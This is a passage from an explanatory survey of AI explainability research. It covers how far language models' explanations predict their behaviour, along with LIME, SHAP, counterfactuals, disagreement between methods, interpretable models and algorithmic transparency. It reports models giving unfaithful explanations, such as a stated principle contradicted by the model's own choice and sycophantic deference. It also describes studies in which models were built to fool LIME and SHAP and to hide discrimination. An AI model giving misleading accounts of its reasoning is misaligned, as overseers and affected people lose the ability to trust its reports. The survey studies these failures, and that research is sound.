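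The volunteers' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition of the original. For example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The explanation gives a reason to expect either answer. On such questions people scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

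The model judges were also a poor substitute for people here. They agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% for a coin toss.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results from newer models. They turned rows of well-known datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign, and asked 18 models for a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation. Then they took another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the verdict on this second case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

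normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, so explanations removed a third of the mistakes. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by between 4 and 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

Some explanations were badly misleading, however. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would have predicted that it would also stay on course when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve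 into the men.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hide socially awkward reasons. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex or race. Randomness was not the main problem either. Qwen3-32B's answers varied from run to run, so the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%.

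### Learning about the task instead of the model

An explanation can help a reader predict a language model's decisions simply by helping him solve the problem himself. Suppose the model writes that an applicant's industry is losing jobs. The officer may then judge similar applicants better and, if the model is usually right, also predict its decisions better. A newspaper report of the same job losses would have helped him just as much.

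Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Models' own explanations were consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five model families, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the workings of the model they were explaining.

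A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some of the explanations it received were the models' own. Others were *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Hong and Roth found these by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the output changed, then put them into words with a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the judge's rate of exactly correct predictions.

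| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted one sentence did better than a fluent rewrite, and much better than the models' own post-hoc explanations. Chains of thought did best, although they had shown no advantage in January. The change of task may explain the difference. In one example, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge, which had been about to predict a founding date for the Eastern office, then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader could have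 learned from the passage that it mentioned no Eastern office. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the 24.0 for Llama itself.

Comparing predictions with and without the explanation does not remove what the judge learns about the task from the explanation. Poché and colleagues found an extreme case when they replicated ConSim, a protocol in which a judge studies examples of a classifier's outputs, with explanations, and then predicts its outputs on new texts. The category names were hidden from the judge, and an "explanation" that only revealed them beat every real explanation method. Once the judge knows the real names, it can go back to classifying the texts itself.

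When the names were visible, the content of the explanations hardly mattered. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method summed up "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Judges averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling a judge explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. The judges were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and the classifiers were not explaining themselves, so the results may not fully apply to the studies above. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, using several judges, and checking whether real explanations beat one that only leaks the labels.

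### Training models to explain themselves

If explanations can be scored by how well they support predictions, developers can train models to raise the score. Hase and Potts did this by planting cues in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. They compared the model's answers with and without the cue. Another model read the chain of thought and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. They rewarded chains of thought that made this prediction possible. When a chain of thought failed, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers trained the model on the new version.

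After training, the model reasoned that the act in the doughnut question was inconsiderate and that the answer should be yes, then wrote that it would go along with the user's opinion and answered no. It deferred to the user as much as before, but readers could now see that it was doing so. On a set of logic questions, the second model detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

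Hase and Potts put the gain from training at 35 points for planted cues but only 2 points for ordinary follow-up questions, for which they trained the model separately. On two of the four question sets, even that small gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better reasoning. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A model can evidently learn to report the kinds of influence it was trained on without learning to report influences in general.

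Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore looked for causes that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

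The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of such findings about their own behaviour to improve their explanations of it. Five other models predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations helped none of the predictors. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation itself, so relying on a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

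Training worked better when the researchers dropped the explanations and taught the models to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour. On new cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than at least the smaller of the two. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which is some evidence for such access. The studies differ too much to settle the question, since one used short descriptions with a yes-or-no verdict and the other used strange behaviour in open-ended conversations.

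### Why a useful explanation can still be unfaithful

A gain in accuracy means that an explanation carries information about how the model will answer the specific follow-up questions in the test. The explanation is faithful only if the reason it states also produced the original answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe an explanation that was predictive but not faithful. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show was a big hit. A reader who believed this would expect the model to pick the show again, and would be right as long as the show stayed at the top. But when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position had mattered more than its fame, but a test that never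 changed the order would have rated the explanation as fully predictive.

An explanation that doesn't improve predictions may still be faithful. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader. An accurate explanation may also fail to improve predictions because the predictor had already worked out the cause or because the model answers at random.

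Comparing a model's own explanations with another model's gives better evidence of faithfulness than measuring only how much the model's own explanations improve predictions, because the comparison controls for most of what the reader could have learned about the task. By that test, models' own explanations contain only a little information about the models themselves. The gains are also averages, so a loan officer reading a single explanation has no way to tell whether it is misleading. If he is like Hong and Roth's volunteers, he will feel surer of his prediction after reading it.

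## Explaining a single decision

Unlike a language model, a neural network trained to score loan applications can't be asked for its reasons, because it only returns a number. Someone has to infer the reasons for a decision, usually by changing the application and seeing how the score changes. There are several ways to do this, and two correct explanations of the same refusal can be quite different.

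### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. To explain why a neural network refused an applicant, the lender's software would:

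1. make several thousand variations on her application by altering her income, missed payments and other details at random
2. run the network on each variation and record the score
3. weight each variation by how close it is to her real application
4. fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded scores, so that close variations count most.

The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

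Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

where f(z) is the network's score for variation z, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the closeness weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of only 0.02.

This procedure would return the weights 0.05 and −0.8 for every applicant if it were applied to the lender's own formula. With a neural network, the weights can differ from person to person. An extra $1,000 might change the score of someone who earns $40,000 a lot, but hardly change the score of someone who earns $400,000.

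For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that the model had classified one message by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so the model's high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

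### Dividing up the difference from a baseline

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis of SHAP, a family of methods that treat the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is

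φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a *baseline*, such as the average applicant. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i switches from the baseline's value to hers. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i does. In short, the Shapley value is the average change that an input makes, over every order in which one could turn the baseline into the applicant.

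The order in which inputs are switched matters when they interact. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns under $40,000 and has missed more than one payment. An applicant earns $35,000 and has missed two, while the baseline earns $50,000 and has missed one. If the baseline's values are switched to the applicant's one at a time, the decision changes only at the second switch, whichever input comes first. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each input half of the responsibility. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to try, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

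For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the input's weight times its distance from the baseline. The applicant whom the lender refused earns $40,000, has missed two payments and scores −0.6. If the average applicant earns $50,000 and has missed one, the average applicant scores 2.5 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The difference divides up as follows:

- income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
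- missed payments: −0.8 × (2 − 1) = −0.8

Adding these to the baseline gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.6, her score.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that have three properties: they add up to the output, they give nothing to a missing input, and an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. The proof applies only once somebody has decided what to put in place of a missing input, so it doesn't guarantee one right answer. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers have applied Shapley values in many ways, with very different results.

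The table shows how much this choice matters for the applicant. In every row, the baseline's score and the two attributions add up to −0.6.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant ($50,000, one missed payment) | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Typical approved applicant ($80,000, none missed) | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| All inputs at zero ($0, none missed) | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |

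The main reason for her low score is missed payments in the first row and income in the second, while in the third her income counts in her favour. All three are correct. The first row explains why she scored lower than most applicants, the second explains what separates her from people who got loans, and the third gives each term of the formula separately.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model gave one high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first set of figures would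 have concluded that these three factors did not matter.

Even the average applicant is an odd choice of baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible case with the average output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls an average baseline reasonable for linear models, but any input at its average is then given an attribution of zero. If an applicant earned exactly the average income of $50,000, the explanation would show no effect of income, however heavily the lender weighted it. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks that model physical systems, recommends always reporting the baseline with the attribution.

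An explanation also depends on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a model's accept-or-reject decision instead of the probability behind it can change the sign of an input's attribution and can change which input is most important.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, ideally the smallest such change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, during a debate over whether European law gives people a right to an explanation. In their example, a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have approved it if the income had been £45,000. They wanted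 explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic.

The applicant with two missed payments would have got her loan if she had missed only one, since 2 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.2. She would also have got it with an income just above $52,000. Whether earning $12,000 more is a smaller change than missing one fewer payment depends on how one measures distance, and Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have never agreed on a measure. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. This applicant, for example, may be able to find a better-paid job but can't undo a missed payment.

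An attribution is little help in finding these changes. Her income has an attribution of −0.5 relative to the average applicant, but with the average income of $50,000 she would have scored −0.1 and still been refused the loan. However, if a letter mentions only the missed payment, she won't learn from it that her income also counted against her.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. But this only shows how the model responds when everything else in the application stays the same. In practice, a new job that raised a loan applicant's income might also reset her years with her current employer to zero. If the model used that figure, she could raise her income as advised and still not get the loan.

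### Highlighting part of an image, or showing a similar case

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. A common way to make one is to calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME can produce a similar picture by greying out patches of the image and seeing which ones most affect the output.

These maps can expose a fault in a model. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces an example in which a model mistook a husky for a wolf and LIME highlighted the snow in the background. But a map shows only which pixels mattered, not how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two nearly identical maps for one picture of a dog, one explaining the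 label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

An *example-based explanation* is a similar past case, such as another applicant who earned $41,000, missed two payments and did not get a loan. It is easy to understand, but the officer has to guess which similarities mattered.

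### How checking the reasons could earn trust

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model in general from trusting one prediction enough to act on it. They describe a doctor whose software diagnoses flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. Because the doctor knows about flu, she can judge whether these are good reasons and accept or reject the diagnosis without understanding the model as a whole.

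The loan officer could do the same. Suppose an attribution shows that two missed payments account for most of an applicant's low score, and he knows that one of them was the bank's own mistake. He has a good reason to overrule the model. If the applicant did miss both payments, he has more reason to follow the model than he had before seeing the attribution.

For this to work, the explanation must be faithful and the user must be able to judge it. Faithfulness differs from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Suppose the network marked the applicant down because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her missed payments. The officer checks the payment record, finds it correct and approves a decision that the model made for a different reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it directs his attention to the wrong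 fact.

### Unstable explanations and unrealistic inputs

Methods that use random samples can give different answers each time. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. Using 100 random baseline cases, they attributed −10 to the hour of day and 8 to whether it was a working day. But the 95% confidence intervals ran from −36 to 15 and from −1 to 12, so even the signs were uncertain. When they used all the test data, the intervals shrank to between 0 and 5.1 and between 0.6 and 2.0.

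A more precise average can still mislead. The hour of day had an average attribution close to zero because its positive and negative effects cancelled out, yet it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baseline cases.

Many of the inputs that these methods create are also unlike any real case. Combining one applicant's age with another's credit history may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit. The model's training data included no such person, so its score for her may mean nothing. In a model of people's incomes, Merrick and Taly filled in missing inputs with values chosen evenly from the whole possible range. Nearly all of the attribution for one person then went to capital gains, because the random values had given almost every baseline case a large capital gain. This person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data.

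Creating only realistic combinations avoids this problem but causes another. Merrick and Taly imagined a removals firm whose model recommends every man and no women, regardless of whether they can lift. In their made-up data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, a version of SHAP that preserves this correlation divides the credit equally between being male and being a good lifter, which makes the model look half as sexist as it is. Developers therefore have to choose between testing the model on cases that could not exist and giving credit to facts that it ignores.

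### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

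The researchers then measured disagreement on four datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They explained each model's predictions with LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients. One of their measures, *feature agreement*, is the share of the most important inputs that two methods have in common. A stricter one, *rank agreement*, counts only inputs in the same position on both lists. If one method lists income, missed payments and age, and another lists missed payments, income and postcode, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is zero.

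For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. Disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so the methods may be least consistent on the models that most need explaining.

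Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may use different baselines or measure different things. But a user who needs one answer still has to choose. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

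*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree on an unfaithful explanation.

### Explanations that hide what a model uses

A company may want its model to look fairer than it is. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) showed that someone can build a model that decides real cases purely by race or gender, while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions mostly to harmless inputs. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An explanation from either method that shows no sign of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't discriminate, at least when its owner has a motive to hide discrimination.

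*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether misleading explanations win people's trust. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and all 47 ruled out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted.

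They also built three sets of if-then rules to explain the model. Each set covered the whole model instead of one decision and matched the model's output in 97% to 99% of cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
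| Explanation with race, gender and both relevant facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with both relevant facts but not race or gender | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a determined company could use explanations to mislead people, but it did not measure how often ordinary explanations mislead them.

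It also shows why rules can closely match a model's outputs without being faithful to it. Other facts about a defendant can reveal race indirectly, so rules that never mention race can reproduce nearly all the decisions of a model that uses it. The students' trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, but they could not tell from the 98% match whether the model used either.

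An explanation can also attribute a fault to a model that does not have it. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except to the extent that race is correlated with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model reproduced the scores for the wrong reason, and the accusation was mistaken.

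### Whether users can judge an explanation

A faithful explanation is still useless to someone who can't tell whether its reasons are good. A loan officer who sees "income −0.5", for example, has to know what the baseline is and whether 0.5 is a lot. Broniatowski distinguishes an explanation, which describes how an output came about, from an interpretation, which is what the output means for the person's decision. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be an irregular flow of fuel, but the driver mainly needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic. Broniatowski concludes from psychology research that people's ability to get from an explanation to an interpretation depends on their skills and personality, and that designers should tailor explanations to their users.

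Developers often judge explanations by automatic tests of faithfulness. In a deletion test, they remove inputs, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. If it falls quickly, the explanation probably identified inputs that mattered to the decision.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores predict how useful an explanation is to people. In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases about fraud, credit and other risks. Each case came with the model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, always in the same layout.

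No version of the explanation reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Three versions clearly increased the odds of a higher confidence rating, by around 50% to 60%. The version with a baseline of zero did best on the deletion test, but participants found it among the most confusing. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few inputs, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

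This is a serious problem for the idea that people will check the reasons. If the participants had used the explanations to tell good advice from bad, they should have made better decisions. Instead, several versions made them more confident in their decisions but no more accurate.

### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin thinks that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. Her main argument is that these explanations can't be completely faithful. If a simplified copy of a model matched it in every case, nobody would need the original. A copy that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't know whether hers is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

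Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, when the data consists of meaningful facts such as credit records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by 1% at most. Understanding the results helped far more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin also cites a rule list that predicts repeat arrests as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see immediately that the list treats young men and young women differently, and can object. The judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the charge too, but Rudin suspects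 many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

Lakkaraju and Bastani disagree with Rudin about accuracy. They hold that complex models typically perform better and are therefore preferable in many situations. Most of Rudin's examples involve tables of facts, and a lender that wanted software to read applicants' letters could not use three rules instead. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she believes developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

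Her argument about imperfect copies also doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) share her doubts about building a second model to explain the first, but point out that a counterfactual can be entirely true of the original. It covers only one case, so it doesn't need to imitate the model anywhere else.

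Their main objection is that "interpretable by design" is itself unclear. It can mean that a model obeys known constraints, such as that a higher income never lowers a credit score, or that people can see how the model works. Either way, somebody has to judge whether a model qualifies, and a model that is clear to its engineers may be incomprehensible to an applicant. A huge decision tree is transparent in principle, but a person may need software to extract the few rules that apply to her, which is much like explaining the model after the fact.

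People can also misread a model that is small enough to follow. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the top question as the most important, which is not always correct. The apartment experiments also showed that people who can see a short formula do not necessarily catch its mistakes.

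## Algorithmic transparency: knowing how a system was trained and what rules it follows

A borrower who can read the lender's formula knows that each missed payment lowers her score by 0.8 points, but not why it lowers it by that amount. The amount depends on the training procedure and on the lender's choices, such as which past loans it used. Algorithmic transparency can help explain both. Transparency in the training sense shows what the procedure must produce, and transparency in the disclosure sense makes the lender's choices known.

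### Training with only one possible result

Suppose the lender fitted its three numbers by logistic regression with a squared penalty. The program searches for the parameters with the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly the model fits past loans:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ × sum of the squared parameters

The first part adds up one term for each past borrower, where y is 1 if she repaid and −1 if she defaulted. A borrower who repaid adds 0.05 to the loss if the model gives her a score of 3, but 3.05 if it gives her −3. The second part is the penalty, which keeps the parameters small, and the lender sets its strength by choosing λ.

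This loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The squared penalty makes it strictly convex, so the line passes above the surface everywhere between the two points. The loss therefore has only one lowest point. If two different sets of parameters tied for the lowest loss, the set halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is a contradiction.

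For example, if weights of −0.6 and −1 on missed payments tied, with the other parameters equal, the total loss would be lower at the halfway weight, −0.8. The square of −0.8 is 0.64, while the squares of the two tied weights, 0.36 and 1, average 0.68. The first part of the loss can't be higher at −0.8 than the average of its values at −0.6 and −1.

Without the penalty, there may be many solutions or none. If the lender's records accidentally listed income in two columns, weights of 0.05 and 0 would fit as well as 0.025 and 0.025. With the penalty, the program would choose the even split, because 2 × 0.025² is half of 0.05². Without the penalty, if some weighted sum perfectly separated the people who repaid from those who defaulted, the program could keep lowering the loss forever by making the weights larger.

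With the penalty, retraining on the same records with the same λ gives the same model, apart from rounding, wherever the search starts. An auditor who had the records could check the lender's numbers without repeating the training, because the loss is flat in every direction at its lowest point and nowhere else. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly call linear models transparent because people can understand and reason about the model's error surface.

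The borrower can now get an exact answer to her question. A missed payment lowers her score by 0.8 because 0.8 is the only value that minimises this loss on these records. But she may not find the answer satisfying, since she can still ask why the lender chose these records, inputs and λ. If the lender's staff recorded missed payments carelessly, training will reliably reproduce the effects in the model.

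### Why deep networks lack this guarantee

Deep neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of simple units, and their loss isn't convex. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, reorders the parameters but doesn't change the network's outputs, so the loss stays the same. Halfway between the two arrangements, the two units would be identical and the network would usually fit the data worse, but a convex loss couldn't be higher there than at both ends.

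Swapping units doesn't change the decision for any applicant. But the loss can also have low points where the network makes different decisions about the same people. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order, so two runs can reach different low points. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the loss of such models as elusive and notes that developers have to settle for an approximate solution.

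Two runs of the same training process can produce models that behave very differently. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the random choices in training differed, and all the copies saw the same examples. The copies' accuracy on the standard test was almost identical, between 83.6% and 84.8%, but it varied widely when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies got every such case wrong, while the best got 66.2% right.

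A lender's refusal may therefore depend on chance. If two networks each judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly and make none of the same mistakes, they disagree about 200 people. If the lender records the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, an auditor with the same software and hardware could reproduce the network exactly. But the seed is arbitrary, and a lender could train 100 networks with different seeds and keep whichever suited it.

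Theory has advanced since 2016, when Lipton pointed out the lack of guarantees. Du, Lee and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the usual training method fits the training data perfectly if the network is wide enough. However, the proof applies only to networks far wider than those in use, and many different networks can fit the same data perfectly.

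More recently, Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived equations for the smoothed path that parameters take during training, in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025). The predicted paths closely matched those of real networks. However, the equations cover training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers normally use a small random sample. They also predict the path from a given starting point, so they do not imply that different starting points lead to the same model. Neither result would let a lender predict how its network will treat an applicant unlike those in its records.

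### What a developer can disclose

Diakopoulos and Koliska gave the disclosure sense an influential definition in *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (2016). For them, algorithmic transparency is the release of information about algorithms that lets interested parties monitor, check, criticise or intervene. They held focus groups with 50 people from news organisations and universities, who discussed algorithms that produce or select news. The participants found things to disclose about the data, the model, its inferences and the interface through which readers meet it. Applied to the lender, the main possibilities are:

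| What the lender could disclose | Example | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses an algorithm | A notice on the application form | Applicants, who may not know there is anything to ask about |
| The objective | The model predicts default, not profit | Regulators and consumer groups |
| The training data | Loans the bank made from 2015 to 2020 | Statisticians, who would notice that it excludes everyone the bank refused |
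| The inputs | Income and missed payments | Applicants, who can correct mistakes |
| The formula or code | The three numbers and the cut-off | Auditors, but also competitors |
| Error rates | Defaults among approved borrowers, by age and sex | Regulators and loan officers |

Different kinds of information about a system are poor substitutes for one another. The code that trains a neural network, for example, shows very little about how the network makes decisions, because its behaviour depends on parameters learned from the data. Error rates can show that a model works badly for young borrowers, but not why.

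Disclosure also has drawbacks. The focus groups worried about overwhelming readers, and Diakopoulos and Koliska found that news organisations had little incentive to disclose anything. *From Opacity to Transparency*, on algorithms that evaluate people at work and in recruitment, notes that transparency may reduce interviewees' stress but may also encourage opportunism. A job applicant who knows that software counts certain words can include them even if that makes her answers untrue.

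### Whether seeing a system is enough to govern it

Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. Someone who looks at a system's code may not understand it, or may understand it but have no power to change anything. Learning about an injustice that nobody has to correct may only make people cynical. An organisation can also hide important facts by releasing so much material that nobody finds them, and a system may have changed by the time anyone has studied it. They are also wary of leaving individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. They would rather hold the whole arrangement of people and technology accountable than look inside the algorithm for answers.

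A disclosure can benefit people who don't understand it. Few shareholders could audit a company's accounts, but they are better off because accountants can. Similarly, a statistician could study the lender's records on behalf of thousands of applicants. Experts can be hampered when too little is disclosed, as in the dispute over whether COMPAS depends on race. The program's formula was secret, so ProPublica could only imitate it. The formula would have shown whether race was an input.

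This answers the objection about understanding better than the one about power. A statistician who finds that a lender treats young borrowers unfairly still needs a court, a regulator or the press to make the lender respond.
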